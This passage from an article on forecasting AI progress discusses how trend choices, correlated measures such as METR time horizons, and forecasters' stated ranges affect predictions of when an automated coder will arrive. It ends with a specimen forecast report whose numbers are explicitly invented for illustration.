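Trends have a better record where a long series exists, if the forecaster picks the right period. For the time horizon, the trend since 2019 was worse than Cotra's judgment, but the trend since 2023 was better: it gave 26 hours for September, while she expected 24 hours in December. Choosing the period is itself a judgment, though, and the faster trends had an advantage because progress stayed fast. If progress had slowed, the longer series would have looked better.

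Elaborate models have not clearly done better than simple trends. In August, the AI Futures Project used task length, coding speedup and revenue to forecast when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three, which he took as some reason for more confidence. But the same person had chosen the inputs to all three, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland's median for an automated coder was then January 2030. Three months later, he thought a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

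Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores would not show that a forecast's chosen endpoint amounts to human-level AI, or that test results carry over to real work. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times METR's, but he later estimated 20 times. That fivefold difference is an error of more than two doublings, regardless of how well he predicts METR's own series. For ordinary work inside AI companies, he estimated horizons at one-half to one-third of METR's, a far smaller gap than Naam's 33-fold.

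Accuracy on one kind of forecast doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. In the 2016 survey, the researchers who did well on milestones gave median dates for human-level AI of 2061 under one wording of the question and 2138 under the other, and their record can't support both. In Todd's scoring, most forecasters underestimated progress on the benchmarks but correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

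### Reporting an estimate

A forecast date is hard to check unless the forecaster also states the endpoint, scale, axis, period of data and curve. Readers also need to see the spread, which people tend to make too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked people for ranges they were 90% sure of. For AI's rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right.

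In their August forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts show how much of the spread a median can leave out.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
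| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agreed on the earliest plausible date, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, which matters a lot to anyone planning for slow progress.

Comparing several measures helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between their errors is ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, three series are only as precise as about 1.15 independent ones. Correlations can easily be this high when series use the same tasks or come from the same organization. METR, for example, produced a large share of the time-horizon evidence.

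A report should also name the observations that would change the estimate. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume a long wait should reconsider if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such triggers are easier to apply when they include numbers and dates.

Below is a specimen report, as if written in December 2026. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

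| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | AI completes, without help, 80% of software tasks that take an experienced engineer a working month (167 hours) |
| Axis | Calendar time, assuming that training computation keeps growing at its recent rate |
| Period | Past two years for measures A and B, past year for C and D |
| Curve | Straight line on the scale given for each measure |
| Backtest | Using data up to December 2024, the method forecast 3 hours on measure A for December 2026, and the result was 5 hours |

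For measures A, B and D, the current result is the 80% time horizon.

| Measure | Current result | Scale | Main estimate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Test tasks, graded by computer | 5 hours | Doublings | 20 months (doubling every 4 months) | 35 months (every 7 months) |
| B. The same tasks, graded by engineers | 2.5 hours | Doublings | 24 months (every 4 months) | 42 months (every 7 months) |
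| C. Share of 100 month-long projects completed | 20%, up from 7% a year ago | Logits | 28 months | 55 months (in percentage points) |
| D. Work that companies delegate to AI | 20 minutes | Doublings | 45 months (every 5 months) | 63 months (every 7 months) |

Measures A and B use the same tasks, so the forecaster averages their figures to get 22 months, then compares that with C and D. The median of these three figures is 28 months, or April 2029. The eight calculations give dates from August 2028 to March 2032.

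Every calculation behind that range assumes that its trend will hold, so the range is not a probability interval. The forecaster might give an 80% range of early 2028 to 2037 to allow for acceleration, a slowdown or a faulty measure, and should say that the extra width comes from judgment. The backtest error equals about three months of progress, which is small compared with the differences between the measures.

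The next results would help to choose between the main estimates and the alternatives:

| Measure | Date | Expected on the main estimate | Expected on the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | June 2027 | 14 hours | 9 hours |
| C | December 2027 | 45% | 33% |
| D | December 2027 | 1 hour 46 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |

If A reaches 14 hours on schedule but D is still under an hour at the end of 2027, the forecaster should stop using A and B to estimate the date, because progress on the test tasks would no longer be a good guide to the work that companies delegate.
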